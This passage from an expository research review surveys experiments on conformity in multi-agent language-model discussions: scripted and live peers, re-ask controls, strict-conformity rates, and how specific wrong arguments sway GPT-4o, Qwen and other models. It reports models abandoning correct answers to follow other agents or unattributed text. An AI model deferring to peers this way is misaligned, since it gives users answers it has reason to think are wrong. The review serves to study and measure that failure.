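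Some of the Wrong Guidance flips also have little to do with copying. Llama3-70B lost 14.7% of its right answers, yet its accuracy changed by only 2.2 points. If its accuracy had started at 60%, those losses alone would have lowered it by almost nine points, so the model must also have corrected some wrong answers while all six agents were naming a wrong option.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng and colleagues varied the length of the history and the size of the majority for two models. With five earlier questions in the prompt instead of one, Llama3-70B's Trust rate rose from 33.9% to 44.4% and its independence rate fell from 35.1% to 28.6%. Majority size had a larger effect. When only three of the six agents followed the Doubt script and the other three did the opposite, the Doubt rate dropped from 69.9% to 32.6%. Much of that drop came with the first dissenter, when the majority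 shrank from six to five. For Qwen2-72B, by contrast, a single dissenter raised one of its rates from 30.0% to 39.9%. An appendix reports that in the protocols without a history, majority size hardly affected Llama3-70B but strongly affected Qwen2-72B.

Larger versions of a model were generally more independent. For example, Qwen2's independence rate rose from 19.6% at 7 billion parameters to 57.6% at 72 billion. Weng and colleagues call their setup a necessary but not sufficient test for conformity, partly because real agents may give an answer before they see anyone else's.

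### How many peers, and which answers give way

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a larger test in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, using 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters. They found no correlation between conformity and the number of active parameters (r = 0.01 on MMLU), but models that were more accurate when answering alone conformed less (r = −0.64). This is compatible with the earlier link between size and conformity, since larger models within a series are usually also more accurate.

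How often models switched from a correct answer to the scripted one depended on the number of peers and, even more, on the questions. SimpleQA questions require short factual answers and offer no options to choose from.

| Scripted peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, bare answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
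| Four wrong peers, stated as certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong peers, each with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty, whereas the smaller and older models tested by Zhu and colleagues conformed more to confident participants. Giving a brief reason added about two points on MMLU and almost nothing on GPQA.

When models abandoned a correct MMLU answer after four peers gave a wrong one without explanation, they switched to the peers' answer 83.6% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong options at random, they would have matched the peers a third of the time. Unlike the raw flip rate, this comparison is good evidence that the content of the script caused most of the changes.

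The model's original answer may still have been a guess, which is easy to overturn. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that lucky guesses make up about 12% of the right answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, so they separately analyzed answers that the model had kept when faced with one wrong peer. Four wrong peers overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA, compared with 73.4% and 84.0% of the rest. This selection also favors answers that are hard to overturn, so the 14.7% and 34.4% probably underestimate the rates for answers that were not guesses.

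Low conformity isn't always desirable, because a model has to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo also tested each model on the questions it had answered wrongly, with peers who all gave the right answer. When a prompt asked models to reflect on their answer, they kept their right MMLU answers 7.9 points more often but accepted corrections 15.3 points less often. The other short-answer prompts had similar tradeoffs. Only reasoning step by step before answering improved both rates, and only on the MMLU subjects where models could work out the answer themselves.

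### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, compared how readily scripted peers mislead a model and how readily they correct it. Four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered, read six scripted answers and answered again. With six wrong peers, the harmful flip rate rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. With six right peers, the beneficial flip rate rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues conclude that misleading a model is much easier than correcting it.

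The baseline makes this comparison uneven. Three of its peers give the right answer, and the other three each give a different wrong one. The right answer therefore already has a plurality, which helps the model keep right answers and correct wrong ones. Switching to six wrong peers is thus a bigger change than switching to six right ones. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model gets wrong are harder, so it may be less able to recognise a correction.

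A follow-up experiment used the same pool of questions and six models, including the original four. It had a more neutral baseline, in which a model was simply asked to double-check its answer. Beneficial flips rose from 7.6% at baseline to 55.5% with six right peers, and harmful flips rose by almost the same amount, from 10.3% to 57.4% with six wrong peers.

### Removing the speaker

A prompt with a scripted majority indicates that other agents exist, and it also repeats the same answer several times. Zhu and colleagues had already reduced conformity by replacing the repeated answers with a one-sentence summary, which suggests that the repetition itself matters. The follow-up, *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026), mainly tested this by deleting the speakers and keeping the answer.

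Their protocol reads the model's answer twice.

1. The model sees a multiple-choice question. Hu and Qu read the probability that it gives to each option letter as its next token, and take the most probable letter as its answer.
2. They choose the wrong option with the highest probability as the target, since this is the model's most plausible mistake.
3. They add the first answer to the prompt, followed by six lines that name the target.
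4. They ask again and read the probabilities a second time.

No text is sampled, which corresponds to temperature 0, so any difference between the two readings comes from the inserted lines. The method also needs no answer parser. In the "no-source" condition, the inserted lines read "The answer is X" under a heading that mentions no person or group. The table gives average results for six open models on seven sets of questions.

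| What the model reads before the second answer | Harmful flips, wrong answer inserted | Beneficial flips, right answer inserted |
|---|---|---|
| A request to double-check (no answer inserted) | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders (no answer inserted) | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| No source: "The answer is X" | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people: "Person 1: The answer is X" | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers who speak conversationally | 66.8% | 63.4% |
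| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Six lines with no speaker mentioned overturned two thirds of the right answers, more than the same lines did when attributed to numbered people. Attributing the lines to an expert panel raised the share overturned by 12.9 points. With a request to double-check as the baseline, the lines with no speaker had about four fifths of the expert panel's effect.

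Several controls tested what the models were responding to. When the lines named an option that did not exist, such as E on a question with options A to D, the harmful flip rate was 15.2%, between the rates for the two conditions without an answer. Rewording each line left the rate at 65.9%, and pushing a random wrong option instead of the most plausible one lowered it only to 60.7%. The label on the text had a larger effect. In a test with two of the models, bare lines overturned 97.0% of right answers, while the same lines introduced as an unrelated random string overturned 52.0%.

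Only part of the 66.5% is movement toward the named answer, because inserting text makes these models change some answers even when the text supports those answers. When the six unattributed lines stated the *right* answer, models still abandoned 25.7% of their right answers, compared with 19.7% after the neutral reminders.

Hu and Qu also compared repeated lines with different speakers. They measured harmful flip rates for two models on two question sets, where a request to double-check gave a rate of 7.5%.

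| Number of inserted lines | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same unattributed line repeated | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
| Each line from a different named speaker | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

Hu and Qu hypothesize that models count repeated assertions as independent evidence. Their own figures suggest otherwise, since each additional repetition made the line less effective. A single bare statement may look like an answer key, while six identical copies would not. With named speakers, the second added 16 points and later ones added little or nothing. Whatever the mechanism, the number of agreeing sources is a poor guide to how strongly a text will influence these models.

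The evidence comes from only six models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and three of them are sizes of Qwen2.5. Numbered people were less persuasive than no speaker only for those three and Mistral-7B. The opposite was true for Gemma-2-9B (48.5% with people, 42.0% without) and Llama-3.1-8B (77.8% and 68.6%). The models also had to pick an option letter immediately, without reasoning. In an open-ended version with two models, the no-source rate was 75.4%, but this was only 26.5 points above the re-ask control, so those models would have lost about half of their right answers without any inserted answer.

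Hu and Qu's result bears more on why agents conform than on how much they conform. The changes still count as conformity, because the definition requires only that exposure to the others' answer caused them, whether or not the model considered who gave it. An agent that adopts any answer in its prompt will also adopt its peers' answers. But measuring *social* influence requires the no-source condition, which most scripted studies lack.

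### When the speaker does matter

Other experiments keep the peers' answers fixed and change only who gives them. Soffer and colleagues showed 12 open models seven scripted peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers were unlabelled, 16.7% when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. Even meaningless groups had an effect, with "blue" models switching to a "green" majority's answer only 4.2% of the time. The differences are larger in people. In a 1990 experiment, their conformity rose from 32% to 58% with their own group and fell to 8% with another group.

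Asking the models to reason first halved the conformity rate with unlabelled peers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. Unlike in Asch's experiments, a model facing a wrong majority from its own group conformed more (21.4%) when an ally from the other group gave the right answer.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, used a question with no right answer, so that peers' opinions would carry little information. Models voted on whether to display an apple or a banana in a meeting room, after the prompt had assigned them a preference and reported that others preferred the opposite. Four of six models followed the others more often when the vote was public than when it was anonymous. A fifth did so when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. The others' opinions were the same in each version, so the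 repeated answer can't explain the difference. The models may have been playing a person at a meeting, which would be an effect of the scenario and not evidence of a desire for approval.

### Frontier models

Most of these experiments use small open models, but Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent commercial models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model every question 100 times with scripted peers and 100 times without, at temperature 1. The conformity shift is the difference between the two conditions in the share of answers that match the peers' answer, so changes caused by sampling alone cancel out on average.

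The models chose a word to fill a gap in a sentence. When ten scripted participants all gave a word that the model sometimes offered on its own, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 49 points on average, ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the model had never offered the word, its share rose by 30 points when it was close in meaning to the model's favourite word, and did not rise when it was distant in meaning. The shift grew with the number of participants up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. The scripted participants therefore mostly moved these models between answers that were already plausible to them. Because several words can fit a sentence, these shifts don't show that frontier models would give up a correct answer as easily.

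*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a single flip rate per model is meaningful. Its tool, SycoLens, replays a question, the model's answer and one scripted line from a user, then asks the model to answer again. A matched control omits only the user's line, and the difference in flip rates is the line's effect. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

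Some of the scripted lines asserted the opposite answer, and others disputed the model's answer without proposing another. On 240 moral judgements, the rankings of the models were similar across the lines that asserted (an average rank correlation of 0.82) and across the polite lines that disputed (0.88), but the average correlation between the two types was −0.01. Telling GPT-5-mini that the opposite was true raised its flip rate by 38.1 points, while mildly questioning its answer raised it by 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The rankings also differed between the two types on a second set of questions with reworded lines, though they cover only ten models. When the models had to answer yes or no, the rankings for the two types were more similar, with a correlation of 0.34 to 0.65 depending on how Huang and Zhang corrected for a shift toward "no".

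The rate also did not show how models changed their answers. On arithmetic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often recalculated when challenged, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when faced with an opposing opinion it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

SycoLens uses one user who pushes back rather than a group of agents, but its main result affects the choice of test. The FlipFlop challenge "Are you sure?" contains no rival answer, so a model that keeps its answer under that challenge may still yield to agents in a discussion, who do state one.

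### From scripted peers to live discussions

Scripts create situations that are rare in live groups. Take the earlier example of an agent that is right 70% of the time and picks the two wrong options 20% and 10% of the time. If five independent copies answer, the chance that exactly one is right and the other four agree on a wrong option is 0.6%. On a harder question, where the agent is right 20% of the time and picks one wrong option 70% of the time, the chance is 24%. So when one copy is right and all the others agree on a wrong answer, the question is usually one that the model tends to get wrong, and the lone copy was right by chance. Scripted tests present the same opposition on every question, including easy ones, so their conformity rates can't be taken as the rates to expect in a live discussion.

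Scripted peers mostly give answers without reasons, while live agents argue for theirs, which could make a live majority more persuasive. But live agents usually reason before they answer, and reasoning reduced conformity in Soffer and colleagues' test. A live peer can also change its answer after reading the model's, whereas a scripted one never does. These differences could raise or lower conformity, and a scripted rate can't be corrected for them without running a live discussion.

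Model rankings may carry over better from scripted tests to live debates. Li and colleagues' pre-debate challenge, also a scripted test, was little help in deciding which debates to stop, but it ranked their newer models much as the live collapse rates did. Rankings also depend on the questions. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, model rankings on MMLU and GPQA were nearly identical (correlation 0.97), but the correlation between GPQA and SimpleQA was 0.65.

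Scripts are most reliable for comparing two conditions in the same model, such as one peer versus four or a named speaker versus none, because everything else can stay the same. Hao and colleagues use scripted peer messages for this purpose alongside live ones.

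## How much of the answer changing in a live discussion is due to the other agents?

In a live discussion the agents write the messages themselves, so an experimenter can't hold the messages fixed as in a scripted one. Instead, the experimenter can save the round-0 answers and collect several second answers from that same starting point, some with the other agents' messages and some without. Hao and colleagues do this with five copies of GPT-4o, making three separate calls for every agent on every disagreement question.

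1. In the re-ask control, the agent sees the question and its own round-0 answer.
2. In the answers-only condition, it also sees the other four agents' answers.
3. In the full-reasoning condition, it sees the other agents' answers and their reasoning.

All three prompts end with the same request to reconsider the question, so the wording of that request can't explain a difference in their results. The full-reasoning prompt may give the other agents more influence than they have in most protocols, because it includes four of their arguments but only the letter of the agent's own answer. Most protocols also show an agent its own earlier text.

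Eight of the 1,048 disagreement questions from MMLU-Pro have no second answers. The other 1,040 questions, with five agents each, give 5,200 agent-question pairs.

| Condition | Answers that changed | Accuracy of individual answers | Accuracy of the majority, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Re-ask control | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Answers only | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
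| Full reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

### Why subtracting the re-ask rate is not enough

The answers-only rate is 9.9 points higher than the re-ask rate, a difference of 513 pairs. If that difference is due to the other agents, they account for about a fifth of the 2,436 changes in the answers-only condition. Because the three conditions share their starting answers, Hao and colleagues can also check whether the same pairs changed each time. Of the 2,436 pairs, 1,342 also changed in the re-ask control, though not always to the same answer. The other 1,094 changed only when the agent could see its peers' answers. Another 581 pairs changed in the re-ask control but not in the answers-only condition, so the 513 is the difference between 1,094 and 581.

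If agents ignored their peers, the two one-sided counts would be about equal, so the excess of 513 is good evidence that peers' answers cause changes. But 513 is a net figure. Seeing that others agree may keep an agent from changing its answer, which would offset some of the changes that peers caused.

Subtracting the re-ask rate from the rate of change with peers' answers fails badly for Qwen3-Plus. It changed 74.1% of its answers when re-asked and only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers, which would make the peers' contribution minus 26 points. Hao and colleagues suggest that peers' answers steady a model that is very unstable when asked to reconsider. Yet in 169 of the about 437 cases where its agents kept their answer on the re-ask, they still adopted a peer's answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more stable, changing 11.9% of its answers when re-asked. It had 84 re-ask changes and 136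 adoptions of a peer's answer in cases where it had kept its own, while GPT-4o had twice as many re-ask changes as adoptions.

### Strict conformity

Hao and colleagues therefore classify each pair by its pattern of answers. Their conformity rate counts changes from an answer that survived the re-ask to one that a peer held in round 0, and they call such changes **strict conformity**. On MMLU-Pro the rate is

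$$\text{strict-conformity rate} = \frac{960}{5{,}200 - 1{,}923} = \frac{960}{3{,}277} = 29.3\%.$$

| Pattern | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Changed on the re-ask | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% |
| Changed to a peer's answer only after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8% |
| Same answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32.4% |

The 960 pairs are also 39.4% of the changes in the answers-only condition. This share is the closest estimate of how many changes the peers caused, but it relies on a single re-ask, so it misses some changes that peers caused and includes some that they did not.

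On GPQA-Diamond, where five agents gave almost the same rate, it ranged from 20.8% to 32.6% with three to eleven agents, without rising steadily.

### Harmful, beneficial and neither

Strict conformity identifies where a change came from, not whether it helped. A summary of the June version of the paper by Hao and colleagues describes much of the convergence as "harmful social compliance", which could lead readers to take the 29.3% as a rate of harm. The paper's current version divides the changes by direction.

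| Pattern | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on the re-ask | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Changed only after reading the reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Less than a third of the strict-conformity changes were harmful, and a slightly larger share were beneficial. Of the changes that affected correctness, 54.2% were corrections (95% interval 50.5% to 57.9%). Corrections were also at least as common as harmful changes in the other seven combinations of model and question set that Hao and colleagues tested, but those samples are too small to rule out an even split.

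Among the pairs that were stable on the re-ask, agents that started wrong switched to a peer's right answer in 37.9% of the 920 cases where a peer had it. In another 891 cases, the agent started wrong and no peer had the right answer, so adopting a peer's answer could not have corrected it. Including those cases lowers the rate to 19.3% of 1,811. That is close to the 20.1% rate at which the 1,466 agents that started right switched to a peer's wrong answer, which makes the agents look indifferent to correctness when all the stable pairs are counted.

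Agents also differ in how many peers agree with them. Agents with the right answer usually had peers who agreed, and 768 of the 1,466 shared their answer with three of the four others. Hao and colleagues break the rates down by the number of peers who agreed.

| Peers who share the agent's answer | Right answer lost, answers only | Wrong answer corrected, answers only | Right answer lost, full reasoning | Wrong answer corrected, full reasoning |
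|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% | 95.9% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% | 61.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% | 24.9% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |

The columns for wrong answers cover only agents with at least one right peer. When Hao and colleagues weight both groups to the same mix of allies, agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one 8.8 points more often than agents with the right answer switch to a wrong one (interval 4.3 to 13.4). With full reasoning, the difference is 8.3 points. GPT-4o therefore does somewhat better than it would by following the headcount.

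The number of allies an agent has seems to matter far more than whether it is right, but as with Wynn and colleagues' lone agents, the pattern may partly reflect which answer the model already favours. To separate the peers' influence from the model's own preference, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that gave the same wrong answer when asked again, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. Each agent faced all four versions of the same question, so differences between questions can't explain the rise. When the peers were evenly split between right and wrong answers, most agents chose the right one.

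These rates apply to disagreement questions, where the model's answers are least stable. Hao and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus on cases that both had answered correctly in round 0, mostly on questions where GPT-4o's copies had not disagreed. Three anonymous peers backed one wrong answer and a fourth backed the right one. GPT-4o gave up its right answer in 5.1% of 14,055 cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. On the disagreement questions, GPT-4o agents in the same position, with one ally, gave up the right answer 41.6% of the time. The wrong answer in the easier test may also have been less persuasive, because the experimenters supplied it, whereas GPT-4o's own copies had chosen the wrong answer on the disagreement questions.

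### Predicting harmful changes and discouraging them

Hao and colleagues tried to predict which agents with stable, correct answers would adopt a wrong one. They scored each predictor by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen agent that changed above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Information about the peers alone, such as how many of them held the same wrong answer, scored 0.789. Information about the agent itself, such as its confidence, scored 0.479, which is no better than guessing.

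Hao and colleagues also tested a prompt that tells agents not to change their answer just because others chose differently, but only if they can identify a concrete mistake. Among the agents that were right and stable and had the highest predicted risk, the prompt cut harmful changes by 13.6 points and raised accuracy by 14.6 points. In practice, those agents can't be selected because nobody knows in advance which agents are right. When they instead targeted the 20% of all agents most likely to adopt any peer answer, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points, beneficial ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. A prompt that makes agents more independent also blocks corrections, as Hussain and Nielbo found with scripted peers.

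### What a single message does

The full-reasoning condition mixes good and bad arguments, so Hao and colleagues also wrote messages to see which part of them persuades. They used 500 agent-question cases from 100 questions. The prompt presents the right answer as the agent's own earlier answer and shows one peer who gives a particular wrong answer. The peer's message takes one of four forms:

- the bare answer;
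- the answer with a statement that it is correct;
- the answer with generic praise, for example that it fits the context of the question and that there is no clear reason to exclude it;
- the answer with a plausible but wrong argument about this particular question, which GPT-5.4 wrote.

| Message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
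| Statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic praise | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Specific wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models gave the peer's wrong answer more often after a specific wrong argument than after generic praise, by 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 18.0 for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with a bare statement that the answer was correct, generic praise raised GPT-4o's rate by 13.4 points, lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 12.0 and made little difference to Qwen3-Plus's. Part of the longer messages' effect may come from their length, since generic praise adds about 130 tokens to the bare statement and the specific argument adds about 100 more.

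Even for GPT-4o, the effect of generic praise varied between versions of the experiment. In a second version, with different calls and messages, praise added only 2.0 points over the bare answer, and the specific argument added another 12.2. That version also had a re-ask control, in which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 8.2% of the time without seeing it from a peer. It chose that answer 63.6% of the time after seeing the bare answer from one peer, so most of the switching to the wrong answer in this experiment depended on the message.

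The 64% does not mean that GPT-4o gives up most of its right answers when one peer disagrees. Hao and colleagues picked questions on which it had seemed prone to lose the right answer. In 247 of the 500 cases, it had not given the right answer in round 0, although the prompt told it that it had. In 193 of these, its real answer had been the one the peer now proposed, so "adopting" it meant returning to its own choice. The other two models faced the same cases, which were selected for GPT-4o's weaknesses, so their lower rates don't show that they are harder to persuade in general.

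A further test shows that a single call is weak evidence of how a model responds. Hao and colleagues selected 145 of these cases in which GPT-4o had kept the right answer both on the re-ask and after seeing a peer's wrong answer without its reasoning. When they ran new calls on the same cases, with somewhat different prompts and messages, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer 45.5% of the time after seeing only the peer's answer. Some of the 487 pairs that changed only after reading the reasoning might also have changed after seeing the answers alone, if the experimenters had asked again.

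### Ten agents and a control with irrelevant text

A discussion also makes the prompt much longer, and the extra text could disturb an agent regardless of its content. Bertalanič and Fortuna can test this because they compare discussion and re-asking with a control in which agents read texts about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of their groups of ten agents after the last round, with the longer token limit on MMLU-Hard.

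| Task and model | Discussion | Re-ask | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Re-asking beat discussion in all six comparisons, although both differences for Llama-3.1-8B are within chance. Unrelated reasoning beat discussion in five of the six. The unrelated-reasoning control separates two sources of Ministral-3-8B's large loss on GSM-Hard. The group scored 17.0 points lower after reading about other problems than when re-asked, and a further 10.6 points lower after reading about the same problem. More than half of the loss therefore occurred without agents seeing their peers' views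 on the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge that the unrelated texts are coherent solutions, so agents may pick up useful arithmetic steps or formatting from them. This could be why Qwen2.5-7B did best in that arm.

To explain the losses, they use three further measures:

- The **vulnerability rate** is the share of right answers that become wrong in the next round, so it is the harmful flip rate between neighbouring rounds. The corresponding rate for wrong answers that become right is the recovery rate.
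- **Modal adoption** (they call it modal sycophancy) is meant to measure how often an agent abandons its own reasoning for the most common answer among its peers.
- The **oracle gap** is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer, minus the share on which the group's vote is right.

| Task and model | Vulnerability | Recovery | Modal adoption | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
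| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73.4% | 5.7 points |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 26.5% | 32.3 points |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 58.4% | 9.3 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 85.5% | 13.7 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 80.5% | 19.0 points |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 70.2% | 24.3 points |

Like a raw flip rate, each measure has to be compared with a control. Qwen2.5-7B's vulnerability rate on GSM-Hard was 6.9% in discussion, 6.2% on the re-ask and 7.1% with unrelated reasoning, so its agents lost right answers about as often without their peers as with them. For Ministral-3-8B, whose rate was 70.0%, discussion did affect the group's answers. In 100 of 300 question runs, re-asking gave the right answer and discussion gave a wrong one, and in 56% of these a majority of the agents had been right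 in round 0.

Modal adoption does not measure how often agents abandon their answers, as the chance matches with unrelated texts already suggested. In two smaller experiments, Bertalanič and Fortuna explicitly define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common peer answer, whether or not they changed their answer. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on had a modal adoption of 93.8% to 97.4% but changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of its answers. The 85.5% in the table therefore can't be compared with Hao and colleagues' 29.3%.

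Scattered answers can produce a large oracle gap, which Bertalanič and Fortuna interpret as knowledge that conformity made the group discard. Ten agents guessing among four options would include the right answer about 94% of the time but would usually vote for a wrong one. On MMLU-Hard, re-asking produced a larger gap than discussion for all three models (21.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 22.7 for Ministral-3-8B and 41.7 for Llama-3.1-8B), even though the votes after re-asking were more accurate. The evidence that discussion did harm is stronger for Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard, where the gap was 32.3 points after discussion and 18.7 after re-asking.

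### Private answers before and after a discussion

An agent's answer in front of others may differ from the one it gives alone afterwards. *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo national identities and survey questions about international relations. Five agents answered privately, discussed the question, then answered privately again. The questions have no right answer, so the experiment measures only whether an opinion changed.

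Baltaji and her co-authors use "conformity" to mean that an agent agrees with the others during the discussion but differs from them in both private answers. This is narrower than the usual definition because it leaves out agents that the discussion persuaded. The table shows how often the second private answer differed from the first when the prompt asked agents to debate.

| Split of the first private answers | Agents with the largest group's answer | Agents alone with their answer or in the smaller group |
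|---|---|---|
| All five the same | 29.0% | |
| Four to one | 46.4% | 53.5% |
| Three to two | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Three, one and one | 53.9% | 75.8% |

Nearly three in ten agents changed their answer in groups where everybody had agreed. In groups split four to one, the lone dissenter was only seven percentage points more likely to change than a member of the majority. Pressure from the majority should produce a much larger difference, so much of the changing probably has another cause. The experiment had no control that re-asked GPT-3.5-Turbo without a discussion, so we can't tell how often it would have changed these answers anyway.

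Their measure of public agreement has the same problem. Agents whose private answer stayed the same departed from it in an average of 71% of their statements in the discussion when the group was unanimous, and 43% when they were lone dissenters. Agents departed from their private view most often when nobody had disagreed with it. Errors may explain part of this, since a model extracted the opinions from the discussion and sometimes got them wrong.

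Baltaji and colleagues identify one kind of change, which they call confabulation, that the other agents' answers can't explain. When the prompt told agents to debate and stand by their opinions, 15.6% of the final private answers matched neither any agent's first answer nor anything said in the discussion, compared with 8.9% when it asked them to collaborate. The researchers note that random sampling may be responsible. Agents also spoke as a nationality other than their own in 3.1% of debate messages and 0.3% of collaborative ones.

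### Does discussion beat re-asking?

If peers cause some of the changes, we can judge whether those changes help by the group's accuracy. The three experiments with a re-ask control seem to give conflicting results on this.

| | Hao and colleagues | Bertalanič and Fortuna | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Five copies of GPT-4o | Ten copies of a 7–8 billion parameter model | Three copies of one model |
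| Revisions after round 0 | One | Two | Three |
| A re-asked agent sees | Its previous answer | Its previous answer | Its whole previous response |
| Accuracy of discussion minus re-asking | 0.0 points | −1.7 to −27.6 points | +1.4 to +4.8 points |

In Hao and colleagues' experiment, reading peers' full reasoning raised individual accuracy by 3.7 points over re-asking on questions where the agents disagreed. Compared with re-asking, it corrected the majority vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. Majority-vote accuracy over all 4,900 questions therefore differed by 0.00 points (±0.59), although the discussion used 57% more tokens than re-asking.

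Li and colleagues' re-ask control, which they call private revision, was less accurate than discussion in all twelve of their multiple-choice comparisons. It also produced fewer right answers than discussion in all eleven combinations of reasoning model and task, and in seven of these the interval for the difference excludes zero. The largest difference was for gpt-oss-20b at low effort on MATH, where private revision produced 50 fewer right answers out of 1,324.

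These comparisons count a tie as wrong, which favours discussion because re-asked agents stay split more often. Suppose that on 100 questions a discussing group gets 75 right, 23 wrong and 2 tied, while a re-asked group gets 72 right, 20 wrong and 8 tied, so discussion leads by three points. Suppose also that six of the re-asked group's ties and one of the discussing group's are between the right answer and one wrong answer. Breaking ties at random would then add, on average, three right answers to the re-asked group and half of one to the discussing group, which would cut the lead to half a point.

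When Li and colleagues scored ties as if they were broken at random, the gap shrank to at most 1.6 points. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore came from settling ties, which a random choice would have done nearly as well. Random tie-breaking takes almost no computation, so this scoring is fairer for a system that must always answer. If the system can pass undecided cases to a person, private revision looks even better, because it also produced fewer collapses into a wrong majority.

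When ties are credited, Li and colleagues' results are close to Hao and colleagues' result of zero and slightly favor discussion. Ties could also affect the other two comparisons, since five agents can split two, two and one, and ten can split evenly. The large losses come from small models, and the largest is from Ministral-3-8B on GSM-Hard. The remaining losses in Bertalanič and Fortuna's table are between 1.7 and 6.0 points, most of them on sets of only 100 questions.

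In some of Bertalanič and Fortuna's smaller tests, discussion beat re-asking. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard after discussion and 87.0% after re-asking, but on GSM-Hard it scored 72.0% after discussion and 73.6% after re-asking. A group of five Llama-3.1-8B and five Ministral-3-8B agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after discussion and 50.0% after re-asking. The 62.0% was higher than the score of a group made up only of either model, whether after discussion or re-asking. On MMLU-Hard, the same mixture scored 6.5 points lower after discussion than after re-asking, and a mixture of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B scored lower after discussion on both tasks. Each mixture was run only once. Agents in a mixed group can learn something from their peers that another copy of the same model would be less likely to supply, but the GSM-Hard result needs repeating before it counts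 as evidence that they do.

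## Who persuades whom?

Comparing discussion with re-asking shows how much agents influence one another overall, but not whose answers the others adopt. That distinction matters most in mixed groups, such as those where Wynn and colleagues combined stronger models with a weak one and saw their clearest losses. Researchers study it with a persuasion matrix, which breaks down answer changes by pair of agents.

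### Building a persuasion matrix

The matrix has a row for each agent as persuader and a column for each agent as listener. Agent $i$ has an opportunity to persuade agent $j$ whenever the two hold different answers and another round follows. If $j$ gives $i$'s answer in that next round, it counts as an adoption. Each entry is the number of adoptions divided by the number of opportunities:

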